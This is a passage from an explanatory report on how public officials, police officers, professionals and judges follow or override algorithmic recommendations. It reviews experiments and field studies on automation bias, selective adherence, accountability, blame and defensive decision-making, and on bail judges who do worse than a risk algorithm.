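Contrary to the theory's prediction, the civil servants let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go less often (5.0% of cases) than the Dutch teacher (8.3%), an odds ratio of 0.57 (interval 0.35 to 0.91). Summaries of the research sometimes omit this result. For example, VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* reports that the study found selective adherence but does not mention that the civil servants showed none.

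Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its criteria, to select benefit applications for closer checks. Officials then wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with dual nationality, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, the government resigned in January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began on 2 February.

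Chance alone is not a good explanation for the difference between citizens and civil servants, because the two intervals do not overlap. But the researchers surveyed citizens before the scandal reached its peak and civil servants after it, so the kind of participant and the date changed together. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to survey civil servants before the peak or citizens after it.

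Among the 498 civil servants in the survey who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that was not significant. If those 498 were split about evenly between the two kinds of advice, the figures for everyone else were roughly 3.6% and 8.5%. Both groups thus treated the consultants alike, but the civil servants who knew about government algorithms were warier of the algorithm. The scandal may have put them off, or people who follow news about technology may have been more sceptical to begin with. Only a third of the whole sample mentioned the scandal when asked for an example.

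This check concerns wariness of algorithms. It does not explain why civil servants were more lenient towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher regardless of whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. They may have learned from the scandal, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc believe. The researchers acknowledge that the civil servants may also have given the answer that looked best, since they belonged to a survey panel run by a government-owned research programme and the government had just fallen over discrimination. The researchers are less persuaded that professional training made the difference, because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. The civil servants were also older than the citizens (55 on average, against 47), but age had made no significant difference to how citizens responded to the teacher's name.

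The scandal is therefore a plausible explanation for the distrust of algorithms, but a less certain one for the absence of prejudice. Even if it explains both, nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The scandal also shows that officials who review cases do not always correct an algorithm's bias. Tax employees checked the flagged applications by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled that their investigations had been discriminatory too.

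### Advice that matches professional judgement

Officials also have beliefs that come from training and experience rather than stereotypes. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) in which they had to help cordon off the area around the crime. The officers saw a map with two places where they could wait for the offenders. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place would seem right to a police officer. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually escape by motorway in fast cars. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended either the place that would seem right or the other one, at random.

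Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, the average was 5.26 when the advice matched professional judgement and 4.73 when it did not. After the researchers accounted for repeated answers by the same officer, the estimated effect of a match was 0.38 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.62. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. This conclusion is too strong, because average trust in advice that did not match professional judgement was still above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

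A sensible officer would also show the pattern they call confirmation bias. Suppose the officer and the system each pick the better of two places 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the recommendation is right about 84% of the time when they agree. It is right half of the time when they disagree, so the officer should trust the system more when it agrees with her. This is a bias only if she gives her own opinion more weight than its accuracy deserves, and the experiment did not measure anyone's accuracy.

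It also provides little evidence of how far the recommendations changed what officers did. Some participants chose a place without a recommendation and could have served as a baseline, but the researchers left them out because their hypotheses did not concern that group. The link between trust and following advice is a correlation. An officer who had already decided to wait by the motorway may have reported more trust in the system because it recommended that spot.

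### Weak adherence and biased outcomes

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment that did have a measurable right answer. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, not public officials, but they had the same formal power to accept or reject advice. The full report is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), and a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describes the method and results.

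The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a sum to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both. Each professional then made twelve choices between two applicants, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no advice. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed, and the researchers told those with a generic model that it might lead them to discriminate.

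The professionals relied too little on the advice, which is the opposite of automation bias in the sense of relying on it too much. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair and generic models equally often. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, and those who had a model earned no more than those who did not.

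Even so, the advice changed who got the job or the loan. Without a model, professionals favoured women. With a fair model that preference disappeared, though their preference for German applicants remained, and with a generic model they favoured men. A biased tool can have this effect even if users ignore it in most cases. If it changes five decisions in every hundred, always in favour of the same group, the other group loses five places.

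The EU Policy Lab, the Joint Research Centre unit that ran the project, has summarised these two findings rather differently. Its first summary reported that human overseers largely ignored the advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024). Its second stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only the second could easily think that the professionals had deferred to the system.

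The experiment is also weak evidence for selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues write that people followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences, but a manager who prefers men will agree with a model that prefers men even if she never reads its advice. The researchers also found that personal preferences did not influence choices more when a model was available than when it wasn't, which is a better test of selective adherence.

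In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described pressures the experiment had left out. They put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and said they rarely found out whether a decision had turned out well.

### What a short scenario leaves out

These experiments used vignettes, short invented cases that participants judge in a survey. Vignettes let researchers randomly vary one detail, such as a surname, and attribute any difference in the answers to that detail. But they leave out much of what might make an official defer to an algorithm.

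The most important omission is probably habit. The flight students dealt with 100 events, and the aid was right about most of them before and after each mistake. The school board members made a single decision, and the score contradicted the written evaluation in the only case they saw, so they had no chance to learn that checking the score was usually a waste of effort. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as officials gain experience with tools that perform well. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the author's own research, which points the same way. People who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time, and when it later gave bad guidance, they had trouble spotting even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece that gives no figures and does not say that the participants were officials,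 so it supports the idea but does not show how large the effect is in a benefits office.

Workload also matters. The Dutch researchers put the contradicting evidence in the same table as the score, where it was easy to see, but the caseworker in the food stamp example has to look for it. The flight task was closer to the caseworker's situation, because students had to look away from the joystick task to check a gauge. This difference may explain much of the gap between the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed and the 5% to 12% of participants who followed the school board score. People may weigh contradictory evidence sensibly when they see it but still fail to look for it.

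Participants in vignette experiments also have no supervisors and face almost no consequences. School board members who overrode the score did not have to fill in a form, and no real teacher's job was at stake. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment earned a few euros. Some researchers have restored one of the missing pressures by making participants justify their choices.

Most of these omissions suggest that real officials defer more than officials do in the vignettes, but some suggest that they defer less. Officials who have seen a tool raise many false alarms may stop paying attention to it, which human factors researchers call disuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so there may be no single rate of deference.

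Officials might follow algorithmic advice more readily if a language model wrote it. The tools in these experiments produced a score, a grade or a recommended location, sometimes with a brief explanation, whereas a language model can produce a whole case summary that reads like a colleague's note. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make such advice seem more credible. In the citizens' school board experiments, more than seven times as many people followed the written evaluation as followed the score. They may have done so because a person who knew the teacher had written it. But if the prose itself persuaded them, they might have been much less sceptical of an algorithm that wrote paragraphs. The Dutch experiments did not test this, because the written evaluation always came from a person.

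### Explanations and deciding before seeing the advice

In the police experiment, explaining the recommendations had no significant effect on officers' trust in them, although designers often hope that explanations will help officials spot bad advice. Half of the recommendations came with a simple reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. When the advice went against the officers' judgement, average trust was 4.73 without a reason and 4.98 with one. When the advice matched their judgement, the averages were 5.26 and 5.25. Selten and colleagues note that a larger study might detect a small effect.

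But more trust would not necessarily have been a success, because a useful explanation should raise trust in correct recommendations and lower it in mistaken ones. The police experiment could not separate these two effects. The Joint Research Centre experiment cannot settle whether explanations do this either, because everyone who had a model also saw how it had graded each characteristic.

Research outside public administration has found that explanations have mixed effects on over-reliance. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can increase it, but they reduce it when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which adds that people also need a reason to check. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) similarly argue that the value of an explanation in law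 enforcement depends on the official, the task and the organisation.

In the food stamp case, a caseworker who reads "Income above the limit, based on average wages from October to December" might know to check the January pay stubs, which takes a minute. "Income above the limit" alone gives her nothing to compare with the file. A list of twenty weighted factors would contain more information but probably help her less.

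Another remedy is to make officials decide before they see the recommendation. The caseworker would work out the applicant's income from the file, record a provisional decision and only then open the tool's result. She could not skip the evidence, and any disagreement with the tool would be obvious. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can take the shortcut. *Trusting the Tool* cites research, not specific to officials, in which such procedures reduced over-reliance.

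Having officials decide before they see the recommendation has drawbacks. It takes as long as deciding without the tool, so an agency that bought the tool to save time will not want to require it for every case. It cannot help when the tool has already selected the case for review, unless the agency hides that fact, as the Department for Work and Pensions does for benefit advances. An official who has committed to an answer may also defend it against a correct recommendation. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment lost money by ignoring good advice, and they could have lost more under a procedure that made them rely on it even less.

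An agency could limit these drawbacks by asking for a provisional decision only in a random sample of cases, or only before a refusal. The random sample would also show how often officials change their minds after seeing the recommendation. If a second team then checked those cases without seeing the tool's result, the agency would learn whether the changes were improvements.

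## How having to record and defend a decision changes it

Few participants in these experiments had to explain their choices to anyone. At work, an official's decisions go into an audit trail that a supervisor, an auditor or a court may read. Knowing this, she might check the file more carefully. She might also accept recommendations she doubts, especially if she has to give reasons only when she disagrees, as is the case on one British Home Office screen.

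### How a record can deter overrides

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why an official might accept a recommendation that she thinks is wrong. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. She expects blame of *a* if she accepts a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, and blame of *b* if she overrides one that turns out to be right. Writing reasons for an override adds a burden of *c* in time and trouble, whether or not she is right.

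Suppose a caseworker thinks an algorithm's recommendation is wrong with probability p. Let a be her loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, b her loss from overriding a correct one, and c the burden of recording and defending an override. Her expected loss is p × a if she accepts and (1 − p) × b + c if she overrides, so overriding is better for her only if p exceeds (b + c)/(a + b).

| Blame for wrongly accepting (a) | Blame for wrongly overriding (b) | Cost of writing reasons (c) | She overrides if p exceeds |
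|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1, for overrides only | 55% |
| 2 | 10 | 1, for overrides only | 92% |
| 2 | 10 | 1, for both choices | 83% |

If she faced equal blame for either mistake and had no form to fill in, she would override whenever the recommendation was more likely to be wrong than right, which is the best policy if both mistakes do equal harm. The form alone raises this threshold only slightly, and most of the increase comes from the difference in blame. If the agency asks for reasons whichever way she decides, c no longer affects the comparison, but the threshold falls only from 92% to 83% because the difference in blame remains.

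Officials can expect more blame for mistaken overrides than for mistaken acceptances even if their manager has no dislike of overrides. Suppose a manager reviews every override but only one acceptance in five, and treats all the errors she finds alike. If each discovered error brings 10 units of blame, an official can expect 10 units for a mistaken override but only 2, on average, for a mistaken acceptance. An audit trail makes this pattern of review likely, because a manager can list the month's overrides in seconds, whereas the mistaken acceptances are mixed in with thousands of correct ones.

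A threshold of 92% is very hard to reach when the tool is good. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a fact justifies an override only if it is about 99 times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right, rather than nine times. The warehouse worker's pay stubs might still be enough, but most of what an official learns in an interview would not be.

If c is larger than a, the official never overrides, even when she is certain the recommendation is wrong. This could happen with food stamps, since wrongful refusals do not count towards the payment error rate.

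The official in this model cares only about herself, but most officials presumably also care about the claimant. If she counts the harm of either mistake as 10, in addition to the blame, the threshold in the third row falls from 92% to about 66%. An agency with conscientious staff can therefore use a badly designed record for longer before it causes serious problems, although those staff will take blame as a result.

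Deterring overrides can also prevent mistakes. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials. The advice was correct in about two thirds of these overrides (20.8% of all trials) and wrong in the rest (9.7%). If a deterrent had halved both kinds of override, participants would have handled the advice correctly in about five more trials out of every hundred. They were poor at telling good advice from bad, and more detailed advice and explanations made them follow the advice more often without improving their ability to judge it. An agency whose officials are equally poor at judging advice might benefit from a higher threshold for overriding it, at least until its tool is used on a kind of case it handles badly.

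### Blame for agreeing and for disagreeing

The strong deterrent in the model depends on b being larger than a, as many legal scholars and ethicists assume. Harry Surden, a law professor, imagined a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits a crime, critics can point to the score the judge ignored, so it is safer for her to follow the recommendation.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested a similar case on members of the American public. In their scenario, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some respondents read that an algorithm had recommended probation, and others read that it had recommended prison. The judge's error is the same in both versions, so the comparison comes close to measuring a and b directly.

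Respondents blamed a judge about equally whether she had followed an algorithm's advice or rejected it. In the first study, with 2,765 respondents, people blamed her slightly more when she had advice than when she decided alone, by 9% of the scale if she had followed it and 6% if she had rejected it. The difference between those two increases was not significant. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. A second study, with 1,423 respondents, found no significant difference between any versions of the scenario, though 60% of the people who started it failed an attention check and were excluded.

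These results are evidence against assuming that the public generally punishes overrides more. But an official's supervisor may react differently from the public. In the second study, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more for rejecting the algorithm than those who trusted experts least. Managers who chose a tool and defended its cost may react like the respondents who trusted experts most. The scenario also covers only a wrongful release, where everyone learns of the mistake. If a judge wrongly jails someone on an algorithm's advice, nobody can find out whether that person would have offended.

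Blame may also depend on the kind of error. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes research in which an AI system's involvement reduced users' perceived responsibility for racial bias. Officials who follow an algorithm might therefore be blamed less for a discriminatory decision than for a fatal one.

Officials' choices depend more on how they expect the public to react than on how it would actually react. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI evaluation that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. They also cite Albright's research on Kentucky judges, who may believe they will be blamed less if they follow a lenient recommendation. An official who wrongly believes that overriding a recommendation is riskier than following it will behave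 as the model predicts until someone corrects her.

### When accountability makes people more careful

The model takes p as given, but an official forms her estimate by looking at the evidence, and accountability can affect how hard she looks. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed many experiments and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

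The effect of having to defend a decision depends largely on the audience. People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt that view, which saves them the effort of forming their own. People who do not know the audience's view tend to examine the evidence more critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will be asked how they reached their decision. If they learn this afterwards, they mostly look for arguments to defend what they have already decided.

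An override screen can easily fail to meet both conditions. The official knows something about her audience's view, because her agency chose the tool and its recommendation is on the screen. The box for reasons appears after she has decided, so she may treat it as a request to defend her decision. *Do the Right Thing* describes a similar effect among advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes made them emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

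The most relevant evidence that accountability helps comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a flight simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit, so an agency that holds its staff accountable mainly for speed should not expect them to catch more mistakes.

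A smaller experiment also found a benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not when they were held accountable.

Earlier experiments by Skitka suggest that accountability for accuracy might help with automation bias in particular, because it gives people a reason to check other information before acting. In three written scenarios, about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power station, participants learned what a computer recommended, what the gauges indicated and how reliable each was. Given all this information, they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had failed to check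 the gauges before acting, rather than ignoring them out of distrust.

Having to defend a decision helps an official much less if she has already checked the recommendation. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an explanation made the AI system's mistakes obvious, and participants, who had nobody to fear if they disagreed with it, followed none of its wrong answers. If a caseworker can already see that a recommended refusal is wrong, more scrutiny of her overrides may stop her from correcting it. An audit trail could therefore reduce automation bias but increase defensive decisions.

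The results for professionals are less encouraging than those for students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline-style accountability demands on pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) reports the same link among students. But this is a correlation, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

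Reminding people of their responsibility may not make them check more carefully. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants using a dashboard with an AI system's recommendations. Some participants read beforehand that the decision was their responsibility, others that the system could make errors, and the rest only general information. The warning about errors increased checking, but the statement about responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this is only a correlation. An on-screen statement that the official remains responsible may help the agency in a dispute, but this experiment gives no reason to think that it will make her read the file more closely.

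None of this evidence comes from benefit offices, and some of it is nearly thirty years old. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, notes that most research on accountability studied people dealing with other people, and that its results may not apply to automation.

### Defensive decisions in a German administration

A survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration suggests that concern about blame affects officials' decisions fairly often, which makes the threshold model relevant in practice. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half were defensive.

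Managers at every level reported such decisions. One had hired an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, although an external candidate was better qualified. Another had kept a senior manager who was harming the team because moving him would have caused conflict. Of the 298 usable examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to superiors. Most managers did not consider legal consequences an important reason, unlike doctors, who often order unnecessary tests to protect themselves against lawsuits. An official may therefore fear an unpleasant conversation about an override more than a court case.

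Artinger and colleagues regard their figures as conservative, because people tend to underreport such behaviour and because superiors with something to hide may not have passed the invitation on, but there are reasons to doubt this. The question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent in organisations, which may have encouraged respondents to remember some. Those of the administration's roughly 20,000 managers who were annoyed by its defensive culture may have been keener to answer. A "defensive component" could also be quite a small part of a decision.

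The survey also found fewer defensive decisions in teams that tried to learn from errors rather than find someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the variables in the analysis together explained only about 13% of the differences between managers. The same people described both their teams and their own decisions, so someone unhappy with work might have given negative answers about both.

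A later experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave scenarios to 315 managers and found more defensive decisions only when a team both felt unsafe and had a leader who was not open and sincere. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) objects that the research uses causal language for hypotheses about correlations. That criticism is fair for survey answers, but less so for an experiment that varied the conditions.

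None of these managers were deciding whether to override an algorithm, and hiring a colleague is unlike checking a benefit claim. The research does show that officials knowingly choose options they believe are worse, and that how their team treats mistakes probably influences how often they do so. An algorithm may make such choices easier. Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* covers officials who do nothing for fear of personal loss. Without an algorithm, a caseworker who does nothing leaves the claim unresolved and someone will complain, but an algorithm lets her close the case by accepting its recommendation.

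### Judging the process or the outcome

An agency can review an override by asking whether it turned out to be right (outcome accountability) or whether the official decided in a sensible way (process accountability). An override can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an official makes 100 overrides, each with an 80% chance of being right. About 20 will be wrong, but if she had accepted the recommendations, about 80 decisions would have been wrong. A manager who examines only the failures will see the 20 or so correct recommendations she rejected and miss the 80 or so errors she prevented.

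*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar distinction for research on AI advice. Researchers often call a person's reliance appropriate if she accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, which they can judge only once they know the answer. The paper recommends instead judging her strategy, which should be to defer to the system when it can be expected to do better than she would. By this standard, a caseworker who overrides the system because of the January pay stubs has decided well even if the claimant turns out to have had a second job.

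Artinger and colleagues also advise organisations to reward good processes, since a decision-maker cannot control the outcome. In the model, reviewing the process would lower b for an official who had good reasons and raise a for one who accepted the recommendation without examining it. Such a review also fits the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found more careful thinking, provided the official does not know in advance which answer the reviewer wants.

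But the chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* discusses weaknesses of process accountability as well as its benefits. Officials may learn to produce the record of a good process without following one. If a caseworker opens the pay stubs for thirty seconds, the log looks the same whether or not the caseworker reads them. And if the approved process is to follow the tool unless one of five listed exceptions applies, an official who overrides it for a good reason that isn't on the list will fail the review. Even if an agency does not hold officials responsible for the outcome of each case, it still has to check outcomes across many cases to find out whether its process works.

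Another option is to make accepting a recommendation more demanding, for example with cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these in an experiment with 199 participants and found that they reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. The benefit probably came from the extra thinking, since a delay alone would not show participants which suggestions were wrong.

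Extra work is a poor way to offset blame. In the third row of the table, accepting would have to take the official 5 units of work, against 1 for overriding, to bring the threshold back to 50%. Few agencies would buy software and then require five times as much paperwork for accepting its recommendations as for overriding them. Reviewing the same share of acceptances and overrides would be more practical. If a manager reviews one in five of each, a and b are both 2, and the threshold is 50% as long as the paperwork is also equal. If only overrides need written reasons, the threshold rises to 75%, because paperwork matters more when there is less blame. The agency therefore needs to equalise both the reviews and the paperwork.

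### Experiments on logging and required reasons

A direct test would give officials the same cases and recommendations and vary only whether the system logs an override or requires reasons for it. No such experiment is known, though one may exist in another field, particularly medicine, where prescribing software often prompts doctors to say why they dismissed a warning. For now, the claim that audit trails deter overrides in public administration rests on reasoning like the model above and on evidence about other kinds of accountability.

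In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a repeat of their earlier Dutch school board experiment. This time, a random group of participants learns before deciding that they will be accountable for the decision. The researchers expect this to weaken selective adherence. Their abstract gives no results, and no later publication of them has turned up. Even a clear result would concern accountability for the whole decision rather than for overrides alone.

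Researchers disagree about whether having to record and defend a decision makes officials more or less likely to follow an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that people examine information more critically when they are more accountable, and so notice more of an algorithm's imperfections. If so, keeping a record could make officials less willing to follow even a good tool. The threshold model predicts that officials will be more willing to follow the tool when blame falls mainly on overrides. Both could be right for different offices, depending on who officials expect will read the record.

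Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered two experiments that should separate some of these effects. Participants forecast demand for products, see an AI tool's forecast and may then revise their own. The researchers measure how far each person moves towards the tool's forecast, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). The first experiment varies whether the participant or an outside team is responsible for the tool's errors. The second, with about 80 people in each group, varies who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance and whether users can challenge the tool's output.

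The trial is due to run until December 2027 and has no published results. It will not directly test a log of overrides, and its participants are online volunteers forecasting sales. But it should show whether monitoring affects reliance separately from blame. The older experiments on accountability could not separate the two because they told people they would be both observed and judged.

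## Statistical studies of overrides in courts, probation and child protection

Researchers who study real decisions cannot plant errors as experimenters do, so they have to work out from the records which recommendations were wrong. They cannot do this from the acceptance rate alone. Suppose an algorithm recommends approval or refusal in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them. The table shows how four officials might review its recommendations.

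| Official | Acceptance rate | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the 50 errors | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 cases, half of them errors | 95% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 95% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 95 |
| Overrides nothing | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Three of these officials accept 95% of the algorithm's recommendations, the figure critics often quote for a Spanish police tool. One of the three makes no mistakes, and another makes nearly twice as many as an official who never opens a file. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, an official improves on the algorithm only when more than half of her overrides are right.

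A high acceptance rate does not show that the advice influenced officials. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports on a Wisconsin court where a judge saw a bail tool's recommendations in some cases but not others. When the judge saw no recommendation, the decision still matched what the tool would have advised in about 70% of cases. The tool was usually harsher when they differed. In 21% of the cases without a recommendation, it would have recommended cash bail where the judge required only a signature, and the reverse happened in about 9%. An agency that saw a 70% acceptance rate in that court could conclude that the tool was influential, when the judge would have reached the same rate without it.

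### Measuring overrides when only released defendants have outcomes

The most thorough study of whether overrides improve decisions concerns bail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, the judges received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The law there allows judges to consider only these two risks. They could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases overall, 12% when the algorithm recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention.

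A judge might override because she is more lenient or stricter than the people who designed the algorithm, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the latter tests her skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the comparison is with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. Her result is the difference

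Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm),

where M is the share of released defendants who go on to miss court or be arrested. Suppose 12 of her 80 do so, which is 15%, and 10 of the algorithm's 80 would have, which is 12.5%. Then Δ is 2.5 percentage points, and her disagreements with the algorithm have made her decisions less accurate.

The judge detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody can observe whether they would have come to court. Leaving them out would bias the comparison if judges tend to detain the riskier people among those with low scores. Assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, or that every one would have behaved badly, only shows that the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm is somewhere between 0% and 98%.

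Angelova and colleagues use the court's rota to estimate how defendants would have behaved if all of them had been released. Which judge hears a case depends on the shift, so defendants arrested at about the same time are assigned to lenient and strict judges more or less at random, and the judges' caseloads are comparable. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Nobody is detained at that point, so the line gives an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group. The estimate is 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing. Repeating this at other risk scores gives the misconduct rate that would have resulted from following the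 algorithm at every release rate the judges chose.

The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the last judge. This assumption is fairly mild here, because at the lower risk scores at least one judge released everyone.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same headline shares. The result held when the researchers counted only new arrests, only violent ones or only missed court dates, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made worst-case assumptions about the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

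The algorithm simply adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of past convictions. A machine-learning model trained on the same facts performed slightly better than the algorithm and outperformed 95% of the judges.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. This is one of the paper's least certain findings. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between about 40% and 97%. It also depends heavily on the estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, which has a standard error of one point. The average rate among released defendants was 15.9%, so a modest error in the 14.7% estimate could account for most of the gap between the judges and random release.

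The paper also notes that releasing everybody would have produced a lower misconduct rate per released defendant than the judges achieved. Total misconduct would still have been slightly higher. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 13 for every 100 people arrested. Releasing all 100 would have produced about 15 cases. Two more cases of misconduct is a small harm compared with jailing 17 people, and such a small increase suggests that the judges detained many of the wrong people.

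Evidence from elsewhere is less favorable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that seeing the recommendations did not make the Wisconsin judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that the tool alone generally did worse than the judge. The two results can both be right because the tools, the courts and the ways of counting mistakes differ. For the same reason, the 90% figure can't be assumed to apply to officials in general.

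### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. Their success was not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise).

To see what these judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 into a "high-skill" and a "low-skill" group. The threshold was generous, since a judge counted as high-skill unless she had at least a 90% probability, based on the data, of doing worse than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Acceptance rates would therefore not have distinguished them. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and police work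 was the only background that made a significant difference; experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not.

The difference seems to come from how the judges used facts the algorithm ignored, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Low-skill judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more lenient than the high-skill judges towards people charged with violence against an adult, or whose report noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a witness, although those facts did predict misconduct.

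Low-skill judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates did not change. Among all judges, the drop was 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. The judge was usually not the one who had released the person arrested for the violent crime, and release rates returned to normal within a few shifts, so the drop is hard to explain as a considered change of mind.

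In another test, the researchers modeled the habits of high-skill and low-skill judges separately, using only the facts available to the algorithm. High-skill judges made better decisions than their model, but low-skill judges made worse ones than theirs. The low-skill judges would therefore have done better by applying their usual standards consistently and ignoring information the algorithm didn't have.

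In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. This fits the court records, but the sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

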